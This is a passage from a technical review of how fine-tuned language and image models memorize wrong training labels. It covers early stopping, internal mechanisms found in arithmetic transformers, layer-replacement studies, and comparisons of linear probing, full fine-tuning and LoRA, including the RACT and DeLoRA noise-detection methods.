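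Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, report results that seem to contradict a late memorization phase. They fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples per dataset. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 consecutive tokens from a training example and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 20. The share of examples it completed exactly rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the model reached its best validation perplexity or task score. This share was higher for larger models, averaging 12.2% across three kinds of task for Pythia 2.8B, 21.8% for Pythia 12B and 25.7% for Llama3 70B.

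But this test measures something different from the memorization of wrong labels. A wrong label conflicts with the correct labels of similar examples, whereas an ordinary sentence in a training text has no such conflict. A model can therefore learn to continue the sentence word for word and learn the task in the same epoch.

The two tests can also cover different parts of an example. In a sentiment dataset the label is only a word or two, so a 20-token continuation must come mostly from the review. A model could therefore recite a mislabeled review and still classify it correctly, or memorize the wrong label without being able to recite the review.

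Small improvements in per-token accuracy can also sharply increase exact recall. If a model's top choice for each token is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it reproduces 20 tokens in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per token, the probability is 82%. Errors don't compound this way when the model predicts a single label, and in a task with few classes it can match a wrong label by making an ordinary mistake.

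Early verbatim recall is a reason to worry about private or copyrighted training text, but it isn't evidence that a model has started to fit wrong labels.

### Choosing when to stop

When to stop training depends on what the engineer wants to avoid. To limit verbatim recall, Slack and Al Moubayed stopped when the overlap in short word sequences between the model's output and the training text passed a threshold. For Llama3 70B, this cut recall from 25.7% to 11.6% but left task performance 7.9% below the best result, which is a large loss if the only concern is wrong labels.

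Stopping when perplexity on held-out data rises can also end training too soon. Ruan and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B after three and ten epochs. Perplexity on the GSM8K test solutions was about 4.5 times as high after ten epochs, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 76.4% against 75.6%. The model had become less likely to produce the reference wording but still solved the problems about as often. Average accuracy on six other sets of problems fell from 60.2% to 58.1% with the longer training, a loss that an engineer would miss by checking only accuracy on the original task.

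Stopping after one epoch can be a mistake when fine-tuning on long reasoning solutions. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same number of weight updates and varied how often the examples repeated. Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% on three reasoning benchmarks after one pass through 51,200 examples and 38.8% after 32 passes through 1,600, by which time it predicted every training token correctly. Part of the gain came from finishing more often, since only 24% of its attempts after one epoch ended with an answer before the length limit. Too much repetition hurt Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29.1% with 8 passes and fell to 12.4% with 128.

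These models had thousands of tokens of reasoning to imitate in every example. In a classification task with random errors, the model learns only from each example's label, so the case for stopping early is stronger. But early stopping doesn't always help. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that large, deep image networks gained essentially nothing from it.

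Accuracy on correctly labelled held-out examples is the most direct signal, and even noisy held-out labels can work, as described above. Training accuracy also helps if the engineer can estimate the noise rate, because a model that fits all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones has a training accuracy of one minus that rate. In the MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes, training accuracy at epoch 5, just before memorization began, was 79.0% with 20% noise and 59.1% with 40%. If training accuracy is well above one minus the noise rate, the model must be fitting wrong labels. But a model that still misclassifies many correctly labelled examples can memorize some wrong labels while staying below that level.

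BERT's plateau makes the exact stopping point less important, and Tänzer and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of epochs can be enough. But the overall score can be high even when the model never predicts a rare class, so the engineer should also check each class separately. If a class has fewer than a few dozen examples, collecting more or changing the output layer is likely to help more than adjusting the stopping point.

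## What changes inside a language model that memorizes wrong labels

A model that has memorized a wrong label may no longer be able to compute the correct answer for that example, or it may still compute it and replace it just before the output. Accuracy can't distinguish between these two cases, so researchers have to look at the network's intermediate results. Much of the detailed evidence comes from arithmetic tasks, where they know exactly which rule the network should learn.

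### Wrong sums in four-digit addition

In *Reason to Rote*, Du and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to complete sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 5485. Of the 40,000 sums in the training set, 5% had answers that were wrong in all four digits, so the sum above might have the label 7143.

The network learned to add before it memorized the errors. By step 4,000, after about 200 passes through the data, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it started giving the wrong labels instead. By the end of training it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly. This resembles the late memorization phase in BERT. The researchers scored only the first digit of each answer, but that digit largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct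 first digit of a memorized sum, the network usually completed the correct answer.

Du and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which applies a transformer's final output step to the values in earlier layers to show what it would answer if it stopped there. In the third of the network's four layers, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%, roughly the rate expected from guessing. In the last layer, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%. The network was therefore still computing much of the correct answer, then overwriting it in the last layer.

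The correct computation might have played no part in recalling the wrong answer. To test this, the researchers used a task with a known intermediate step. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about invented people, for example that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network must first identify Drew to work out the correct answer, but it could memorize a wrong answer by linking the words of the question directly to the wrong name.

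Du and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize the intermediate person from the network's internal values. They then erased the directions the classifiers used, until a classifier could identify the person less than 10% of the time, and let the network continue from the altered values. This substantially reduced the probability of the memorized wrong answers, especially when done in layer 2, and reduced the probability of correct answers to new questions even more. So the network was using the intermediate person to recall the wrong name, even though it didn't need to.

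In the addition network, the researchers traced single exceptions to small changes in individual neurons. One memorized error was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). Before memorization, the neuron that mattered most for this example responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards, it kept roughly the same pattern, but its response to this example fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier responses, the network stopped giving many of the memorized wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly. Because the changes were small and specific, the network could store 2,000 exceptions without losing the general rule.

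These were small transformers trained from scratch for hundreds of epochs, with at most 10% of the labels wrong. The researchers saw the same overwriting in a larger network with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, but they trained that from scratch too. They expect the general rule to fail at higher noise rates. The experiments don't show whether a pretrained model stores exceptions the same way.

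### Why another network fitted wrong sums first

The networks of Liu and Lu, described above, showed the opposite order. Their task was addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | *Reason to Rote* | Liu and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Four-digit addition | Addition modulo 113 |
| Network | Four-layer transformer | Two-layer network |
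| Training examples | 40,000 | About 6,400 |
| Examples per update | 2,048 | All |
| Noise rate | 2% to 10% | Up to 80% |
| Labels fitted first | Correct | Wrong |

In full-batch training, which Liu and Lu consider part of the cause, the same wrong labels push the weights in the same direction at every update. With small batches, each update uses different wrong labels, and a weight change that helps fit one rarely helps fit the next.

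The task itself also favours wrong labels at first. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a follow-up that Lu co-wrote, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that two correct sums sharing one number never have the same answer. For example, 5 + b has a different value for every b, so learning to associate 5 with the answer 40 helps the network with only one correct sum that starts with 5. But a wrong label can repeat the answer to another sum with a 5, and the two examples then reinforce each other.

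The size of this advantage follows from Liu and Lu's setup, in which the training set contains half of all possible pairs. At 30% noise, a mislabelled sum shares both its first number and its label with an average of 0.50 other training examples, compared with 0.15 for a correctly labelled sum. At 5% noise, the average for mislabelled sums is still 0.50, but the average for correctly labelled sums falls to 0.025. This fits Liu and Lu's finding that wrong labels had a larger head start at lower noise rates.

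Four-digit addition gives correct labels the advantage instead. If the two numbers start with 3 and 2, the sum must start with 5 or 6. About 2,500 training examples share this pair of first digits, and nearly all of their labels start with 5 or 6, much as most similar sports articles have the same label. The network can therefore learn a useful approximation long before training pushes it to treat any single sum as an exception.

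Neither study varied the task and the batch size separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. Training Liu and Lu's network in small batches, and the addition transformer on its full dataset at every step, would help to separate the two effects. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) had earlier found some evidence that batch size matters. In *To grok or not to grok*, they also trained networks on modular arithmetic, and those trained with smaller batches more often ended up giving the true answers to mislabelled sums.

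Liu and Lu's evidence that the effect extends to images is weak. After one full-batch update on MNIST with 5% noise, their network gave 10.9% of the mislabelled digits their wrong label and classified only 2.9% of the correctly labelled digits correctly. But a wrong prediction can match a wrong label by chance, an effect Baygorrea and Gomes calculated for single-flip noise. A network that has learned nothing about individual labels and is wrong on 97.1% of images would match a uniformly chosen wrong label on one ninth of those, or 10.8% of all images. Chance could therefore explain the early lead on MNIST without any memorization. This objection doesn't apply to the task of addition modulo 113, where chance matches stay below 1%.

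The correct rule also survived in Liu and Lu's networks, although the order was different. A network can solve modular addition by placing the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle and representing them as waves that repeat around it. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, even in networks trained with 80% noise. A similar filter cut the share of wrong labels a transformer reproduced from 100% to 36.8% and raised its test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. However, the filter works only because the researchers know what form the rule takes. Removing whole neurons doesn't require that knowledge, but it helped much less.

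Networks can also lose wrong labels they have memorized. Doshi and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Their networks first fitted every label and learned the rule, then stopped fitting the wrong labels. With 35% noise, for example, training accuracy would fall from 100% to about 65% while test accuracy stayed near 100%.

### Wrong labels in GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2

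*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* studies pretrained models, with much higher noise rates than in the four-digit addition experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights) by updating all its weights, and Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B by using a form of LoRA. The tasks were the sentiment task described above, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. For the last two, they added noise by replacing correct answers and translations with unrelated ones.

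The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation. The test for each model was the same at every noise rate.

| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean labels | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
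| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

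Fine-tuning with 40% label noise lowered Qwen2's sentiment score from 70.0% to 57.7%. GPT-2 and Llama-2 started near zero, probably because they didn't output one of the expected labels, so even noisy training raised their scores.

Translation scores fell far less in the two larger models, by only about 2 points at 40% noise. One likely reason is that unrelated translations rarely match, whereas in a two-class task every wrong label supports the same wrong answer.

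Finer comparisons from the table are unreliable. Llama-2's score on questions fell to 52.2 at 30% noise but recovered to 73.9 at 40%, and its sentiment accuracy was higher at 30% noise than with clean labels. When the researchers repeated the 40% sentiment run with three other random seeds, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The seed therefore mattered more than the model, and Llama-2's apparent advantage over Qwen2 and GPT-2 may be luck. It also mattered which labels were flipped, since GPT-2's 75.5% came from flipping the labels of especially influential training examples, and it scored 82.3% with random flips.

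The damage seems to come specifically from wrong labels. When the researchers put spelling mistakes into 40% of the training reviews but left the labels correct, Qwen2 still scored 94.2%.

### Which layers change

The researchers then gave each noisy model and its clean counterpart the same test inputs and compared their internal values layer by layer. The early layers stayed similar. The largest differences were generally in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the answer, although Qwen2's translation model was an exception.

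Centred kernel alignment measures how similarly two models arrange the inputs relative to one another, with 1 meaning the arrangements are the same. Clean models trained with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while the noisy conditions used for comparison scored between 0.11 and 0.42, so seed differences alone can't explain the change. In Qwen2's last layer at 40% noise, the score was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted sentiment had changed and 0.61 for the rest, so noise had altered the model's internal values even where its answer stayed the same.

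Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on the others in a transformer, changed much less. The attention weights shifted slightly, mostly in the early and middle layers, and the ranking of the most heavily weighted words stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that noise mainly affects the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each word separately, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test those parts directly.

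A large difference in a late layer can also begin as a small one in an early layer. To find the source, Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned four 12-layer pretrained language models, including BERT, on 12 text classification tasks with random errors in 15% of the labels. After 50 epochs, they replaced some of each model's layers with the corresponding layers from a model trained on the original labels.

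Replacing a single layer, even the most important one, usually made the model stop predicting fewer than 15% of the wrong labels it had memorized. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, undoing memorization completely required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. As a mislabelled example passed through the network, the model's internal values moved gradually from those typical of the example's true class towards those of its wrong label. This shift tended to happen in later layers for tasks where the model generalized better to new text.

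*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) also found that lower layers were the most involved in memorization, although it studied passages of text, not wrong labels. In image networks, memories of wrong labels are easy to disrupt even though they aren't confined to one layer. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) removed a network's most important channels, or groups of related units, until its prediction for a training image changed. This took about 5 channels for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one, and the channels lay in many layers.

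The layer comparisons in GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 are compatible with these results. They show in which layers noise most changes the processing of new inputs, while Dankers and Titov tested which layers a model needs to reproduce a wrong label from its training data. In every task, replacing the lower six layers kept mislabelled examples from moving to the wrong class, but replacing the upper six did so in only a few tasks. An engineer who resets only the last layers of a noisy model will therefore often leave much of the memorization in place.

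## Linear probing, full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation under label noise

Resetting layers removes memorized labels after training. An engineer can also limit memorization in advance by choosing which weights to train. Linear probing trains only a linear classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained model, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it:

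W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the engineer chooses. BERT's attention matrices, for example, are 768 × 768, so each has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 12,288. B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did after pretraining. Many engineers add LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

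Linear probing leaves the pretrained features fixed, so wrong labels can't distort them and correct labels can't improve them. If pretraining has left sports and business articles mixed together in the features, they stay mixed. Full fine-tuning can separate the two groups, but when many labels are wrong, it can also mix groups that were separate. LoRA can do both too, but it can change each weight matrix along only r independent directions.

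### Probing first, then training all the weights

In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in each of 100 classes. They plotted the features of several pretrained image networks in two dimensions. After full fine-tuning with 10% uniform noise, the classes formed clearer groups than before, but with 90% noise they blurred together. The table shows test accuracy for six networks under ordinary cross-entropy, and for TURN, which combines the two approaches.

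| Network | Probe, 60% noise | Full, 60% | TURN, 60% | Probe, 90% noise | Full, 90% | TURN, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 88.5 | 90.6 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 84.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 70.0 |
| CLIP-ViT-B | 74.2 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 72.6 |
| MSN-ViT-B | 60.0 | 67.4 | 79.5 | 22.8 | 5.5 | 54.4 |
| MAE-ViT-B | 48.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 20.3 | 7.6 | 28.8 |
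| ResNet-50 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 49.2 | 0.8 | 59.6 |

Full fine-tuning was better than linear probing for five of the six networks at 60% noise, but linear probing was better for five of the six at 90%. With 100 classes, even 90% noise is well below the theoretical limit of 99%, so the labels contain plenty of useful information.

A linear probe can fit wrong labels even though its features are frozen. An earlier version of the paper, by Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023), also reports accuracy at the end of training. With ViT-B/16 at 90% noise, the probe's accuracy fell from a peak of 64.6% to 39.5%, and the fully fine-tuned network's from 63.4% to 49.6%. The probe may have fallen further because it trained for 20 epochs and the full network for only 5. With 768 features and 100 classes, the probe has about 77,000 trainable weights, enough to fit a good deal of noise.

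TURN keeps the features frozen until it has found images whose labels are probably correct:

1. Train a probe for 20 epochs with the generalized cross-entropy loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the labelled class and q is a constant. This loss can't exceed 1/q, which limits the influence of any one wrong label.
2. Calculate the loss on every image, and fit two bell curves to the losses within each labelled class. Keep the images that belong to the low-loss curve with a probability above 60%, and draw the same number from every class.
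3. Train all the weights on the selected images for one epoch, then return to step 2. The second and third steps run four times.

At 90% noise with ViT-B/16, Ahn and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.3% for the whole method, 45.5% without the probe and 45.9% without the selection. The probe matters because the first selection uses its losses. A probe with the generalized loss scored 81.2% by itself, so the later steps added only about 3 points, compared with 7 points at 60% noise.

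Results on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with labels from the web, show the risk of relying on frozen features. With ViT-B/16, linear probing reached 67.8% accuracy, full fine-tuning 69.0% and TURN 70.3%. With ResNet-50, they reached 7.1%, 66.1% and 66.3%. Clothing1M has 14 classes, so random guessing would also give about 7.1%. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the fine distinctions between types of clothing, which differ from the classes in ImageNet. But ResNet-50's features probably contain at least some information about clothing, so the probe may have failed to train.

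### Four restricted methods on BERT

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, compared full fine-tuning of BERT with four methods that train few weights: LoRA, adapters, prompt tuning and BitFit. They applied LoRA with rank 4 to the query and value matrices. Adapters are small extra layers inside the network. Prompt tuning adds trainable vectors to the input of each layer, and BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its results.

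One of their datasets was BANKING77, where the task is to sort bank customers' questions into 77 kinds of request. They trained every model for 20 epochs. The table gives peak accuracy under uniform noise, followed by the average over the last few epochs.

| Method | Weights trained | Clean labels (one figure) | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 92.9 | 88.8 / 83.4 | 84.3 / 72.6 | 78.2 / 58.5 |
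| Adapters | 0.455% | 92.7 | 88.5 / 85.4 | 86.6 / 78.4 | 80.9 / 67.1 |
| LoRA | 0.111% | 93.0 | 89.2 / 88.3 | 86.8 / 85.8 | 81.9 / 77.5 |
| BitFit | 0.078% | 92.5 | 88.9 / 88.7 | 86.7 / 85.9 | 80.1 / 76.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.024% | 91.9 | 87.8 / 87.4 | 85.6 / 84.5 | 83.2 / 77.2 |

The methods differ mainly in how much accuracy they lose after their peak. At 60% noise, full fine-tuning lost almost 20 points and LoRA about 4, while their peaks were within 5 points of each other. On SST-5, a sentiment task with five grades, the peaks at 60% noise were all between 47.2% and 48.2%, but the averages late in training were 35.5% for full fine-tuning, 38.1% for adapters, 45.7% for prompt tuning and 46.1% for LoRA. An engineer who can stop near the peak therefore gains much less from a restricted method than one who trains for a fixed number of epochs.

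The number of trainable weights explains only part of this. Adapters trained the most weights of the four restricted methods and lost the most accuracy. But BitFit trained almost as many weights as LoRA, and on TREC, a dataset of questions in six classes, its accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.9% at 60% noise, while LoRA's fell from 89.4% to 77.2%.

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also shrank when the errors followed a pattern. Kim and colleagues created these errors by taking texts on which a trained classifier was unsure and changing their labels to the second most likely class. With 60% of such errors on SST-5, the late average was 39.8% for LoRA and 38.9% for full fine-tuning, so the gap was less than 1 point instead of almost 11.

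Restricted methods also fitted the correct labels less well when the data contained noise. Kim and colleagues designed CleaR to reduce this problem. After a few epochs, it uses each example's loss to estimate how likely the label is to be correct. For each example, it then switches the trainable part of each layer on or off at random, with a higher chance of "on" if the label is more likely to be correct. It also penalizes predictions that differ from the model's earlier ones. With CleaR, LoRA's late average on BANKING77 at 60% noise rose from 77.5% to 83.5%. When the researchers reversed the rule in a test with adapters on SST-5, so that examples with likely wrong labels passed through more of the trainable parts, the late average fell from 48.6% to 34.3%.

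### Three theorems about LoRA

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for LoRA's robustness. It gives a limit on how many labels LoRA can memorize, a formula for the best rank and an estimate of when memorization begins.

The limit comes from counting LoRA's degrees of freedom. B and A contain r(d + k) weights, but many different pairs have the same product, because multiplying B by any invertible r × r matrix and A by that matrix's inverse leaves BA unchanged. That removes r² degrees of freedom and leaves r(d + k − r). According to the theorem, when a dataset has more examples than this, LoRA can't fit every possible set of labels.

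For a 768 × 768 matrix at rank 8, the limit is 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 examples. But engineers rarely adapt only one matrix. Steele used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers, and adapted the query and value matrices in each. The updates to these twelve matrices have 146,688 degrees of freedom in total, more than the roughly 120,000 training articles in AG News, the news dataset in these experiments. In BERT, which has twelve layers, the total would be 293,376. At rank 8, the limit is therefore too high to matter for a dataset of about 100,000 examples.

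In the BERT experiments of Kim and colleagues, rank-4 LoRA resisted random label errors even though it had 147,072 degrees of freedom, 17 times the number of training sentences in SST-5.

Adding up the matrices is only a rough guide, because the layers of a network interact. The theorem is also existential, so it gives little information about any particular dataset. Above the limit, there are some sets of labels that LoRA cannot fit, but these need not include a mostly correct set with random errors. Below the limit, LoRA is not guaranteed to fit every set. Classification is also easier than matching exact numbers, because a classifier only has to give the labelled class the highest score. Steele acknowledges these points and describes the limit as qualitative guidance for classification.

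In Steele's experiments, adapters of rank 2 and 4 still fell short of 100% training accuracy after 50 epochs on noisy AG News data, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close to it even at 40% noise. Either a lack of capacity or slower learning at low rank could explain this result.

The second theorem divides the expected error into three parts. A higher rank reduces the error from an overly simple model in proportion to r^(−2α), where α describes how well a low-rank change can capture the task. But it increases the error from limited data in proportion to rd/n, and the error from noise in proportion to ηrd/n, where n is the number of examples and η the noise rate. Minimizing the sum gives an optimal rank proportional to

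(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)).

In this formula, the optimal rank depends only weakly on the noise rate. With α = 1, raising the noise rate from 0 to 40% multiplies the optimal rank by 1.4^(−1/3), or about 0.89, so a rank of 8 would become about 7. If every label were wrong, the optimal rank would fall by only 21%, although the best choice would then be not to train on the labels at all.

Steele tried ranks 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on AG News at 30% noise, and rank 8 worked best. The experiment doesn't test the predicted effect of noise, because it covers only one noise rate and each rank is double the previous one. The derivation also applies to squared error, but the classifiers used cross-entropy.

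The third theorem estimates that memorization begins around a time proportional to

log(1/η) / (γσ_r),

where γ is the learning rate and σ_r is the strength of the weakest signal from the correct labels that a rank-r adapter can learn. Raising the noise rate from 20% to 40% would bring this time forward by 43%. That agrees in direction with the shorter plateau that Tänzer and colleagues saw in BERT at higher noise rates. In the MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes, which had no LoRA or pretraining, memorization began at almost the same epoch for every noise rate.

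The formula's dependence on rank is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The signals are ordered from strongest to weakest, so σ_r shrinks or stays the same as rank increases, and the formula implies that higher-rank adapters memorize later. Steele states that they memorize earlier, and also found this in experiments.

The derivation treats the model's outputs as a linear function of the trainable weights near their starting values. This linear approximation describes early learning better than memorization, which happens after the weights have moved further. It also leaves out much of what distinguishes LoRA. Because B starts at zero, small changes to A have no effect at first, so the approximation ignores how A and B change together.

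### Comparing two adapters to find wrong labels

If rank affects memorization, the losses of two adapters with different ranks should differ most on wrong labels. Steele's detection method, RACT, trains one LoRA adapter of rank 4 and another of rank 16 on the same data. For each example, it subtracts the low-rank model's loss from the high-rank model's loss and flags the label if the result is far enough below zero. Suppose a sports article is labeled "business". The low-rank model gives that label a probability of 3%, while the high-rank model has begun to memorize it and gives it 60%. The losses are 3.51 and 0.51, so the difference is −3.0 and RACT flags the label. With a correct label, both losses should be low and the difference close to zero.

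At 30% uniform noise, Steele reports these results:

| Dataset | F1 for finding wrong labels | Accuracy with RACT | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.1 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| IMDB film reviews | 79.6 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| MNIST | 84.4 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 47.4 | 46.7 |

RACT found many of the wrong labels but barely improved the classifiers. Its 47.4% on CIFAR-10 was the best score in that comparison, but it came from a small three-layer convolutional network. The ResNet-18 that Szczeinca and colleagues trained from scratch reached 73.0% with 40% noise. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence about large pretrained models.

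The capacity limit doesn't explain RACT's success on AG News either. The theory requires the number of wrong labels to be far above the low-rank adapter's limit and far below the high-rank adapter's. At 30% noise, AG News has about 36,000 wrong labels, which is below both limits if all twelve matrices are counted (73,536 at rank 4 and 291,840 at rank 16) and above both if only one is counted (6,128 and 24,320). A difference in learning speed is a more likely explanation. RACT needs two training runs, and Steele's experiments don't show whether it beats the simpler method of flagging labels with a high loss in one model. That method gave Tänzer and colleagues F1 scores above 90% with BERT, although on a different task.

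*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes DeLoRA, a method that compares two adapters of the same rank. A penalty on changes to the "clean" adapter grows during training, so this adapter learns mostly in the early epochs. The penalty on the "noisy" adapter shrinks, so that adapter learns mostly later, when memorization usually happens. DeLoRA treats a label as correct if the clean adapter has a lower loss on it than the noisy adapter.

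With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% uniform noise on TREC, 99.3% of the labels that DeLoRA accepted were correct, and it accepted 96.4% of all correct labels. The corresponding figures on SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset, were 99.95% and 86.3%. Yuan and colleagues compared DeLoRA with selecting examples by low loss. Their version of that method is a weak baseline, because 60.2% of the labels it accepted on TREC were correct and random selection would achieve 60%.

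DeLoRA also uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to choose some of the examples that train the detector and to relabel the examples that the detector rejects. A new classifier then trains on the accepted and relabelled data. On SST-2 with 40% noise, DeLoRA raised accuracy from 64.6% to 95.8%, but GPT-4o scored 91.5% without any training on the task. On TREC, DeLoRA raised accuracy from 90.2% to 97.6%, while GPT-4o scored only 71.4%, so the detector must have contributed there. Without the relabelled examples, DeLoRA's accuracy on TREC was 94.3%.

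Without the penalties, adding a second adapter hurts performance. On TREC with 40% noise, a single adapter reached 90.2%, two unrestricted adapters 77.8%, and two adapters with both penalties 97.6%. The benefit comes from making the adapters learn at different times.

### Capacity, learning rate and training time

LoRA can resist wrong labels because it lacks the capacity to fit them, or because training ends before it fits them. The second effect would occur with any method if the learning rate were low or the run short.

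Kim and colleagues trained every method for 20 epochs, so training time alone can't explain their results. They searched for the best learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0005 for the restricted methods, and between 0.00001 and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company, recommends roughly this tenfold ratio because LoRA needs the higher rate to train well, so the higher rate doesn't mean that LoRA learns faster. Slower learning could still account for some of LoRA's robustness, since it also fitted the correct labels less completely in these experiments.

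Steele trained LoRA on text for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, at most a fifth of any rate that Kim and colleagues tried. This may be why ordinary training still reached 91.5% on AG News with 30% noise. Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning and instead cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which compares how much of its earlier ability a model loses when it learns a new task, not how well it resists wrong labels.

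LoRA can memorize when it has enough capacity for the dataset. The Llama-3.1-8B model that scored 64.6% on SST-2 used a single LoRA adapter with 13.7 million weights, trained on only 5,099 sentences. It scored 97.0% with clean labels, but with noisy labels it ended close to the 60% expected from complete memorization, as Qwen2-0.5B with LoRA did in the sentiment experiment above.

Hyperparameters can matter as much as the choice of method. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), changing the learning rate and the scaling factor for the low-rank update BA barely affected accuracy on the new task but greatly changed the model's behaviour outside it. With some settings, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

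Robustness to label noise also depends on which parts of the model stay fixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, studied CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with texts that each contain a class name. Prompt tuning keeps the class names but changes the rest of the text. They found that the fixed names weaken the gradients from mislabelled images, and that CLIP's pretrained match between images and words also protects against noise. A method with the same number of trainable weights but a new, randomly initialized output layer would lack these protections.

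A direct test would train models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, using learning rates that make them all fit the correct labels equally fast. If the LoRA models still memorized fewer wrong labels at the same fit to the correct ones, learning speed could not fully explain the difference. Training would then have to continue until memorization stopped increasing. If the gap remained, it would point to LoRA's limited capacity as a cause, but if it closed, LoRA would only be delaying memorization.

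### Choosing a method

Probing is the safer choice when most labels are wrong and the pretrained features already separate the classes. An engineer can check the features by training a probe on a small set of verified labels. Probing still needs early stopping or a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels, as the fall from 64.6% to 39.5% shows.

If the pretrained features don't suit the task, they have to change, and full fine-tuning gives the most freedom to change them. It is reasonable at low or moderate noise rates when held-out labels can be used to decide when to stop training. At 20% noise on BANKING77, its peak score was within half a point of LoRA's. At higher rates, it is safer to follow TURN, which trains a linear probe, selects examples that are likely to be clean, and then trains all the weights, than to train all the weights from the start.

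LoRA suits cases where the errors are random and the engineer can't monitor training closely, because its accuracy falls more slowly after the peak. A low rank is a sensible default, but the theorems don't establish which rank is low enough for a given dataset. With a large model and a few thousand examples, even LoRA needs early stopping. If the errors follow a pattern, the results on SST-5 suggest that changing the training method will help much less than correcting the labels.

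## Random errors, patterned errors and what classic methods add

Researchers developed many methods for training on data with wrong labels before most classifiers started from pretrained networks. Pretraining provides some of the same protection, so these methods may add less than they used to. How much they add depends mainly on whether the errors are random or patterned.

### How the classic methods work

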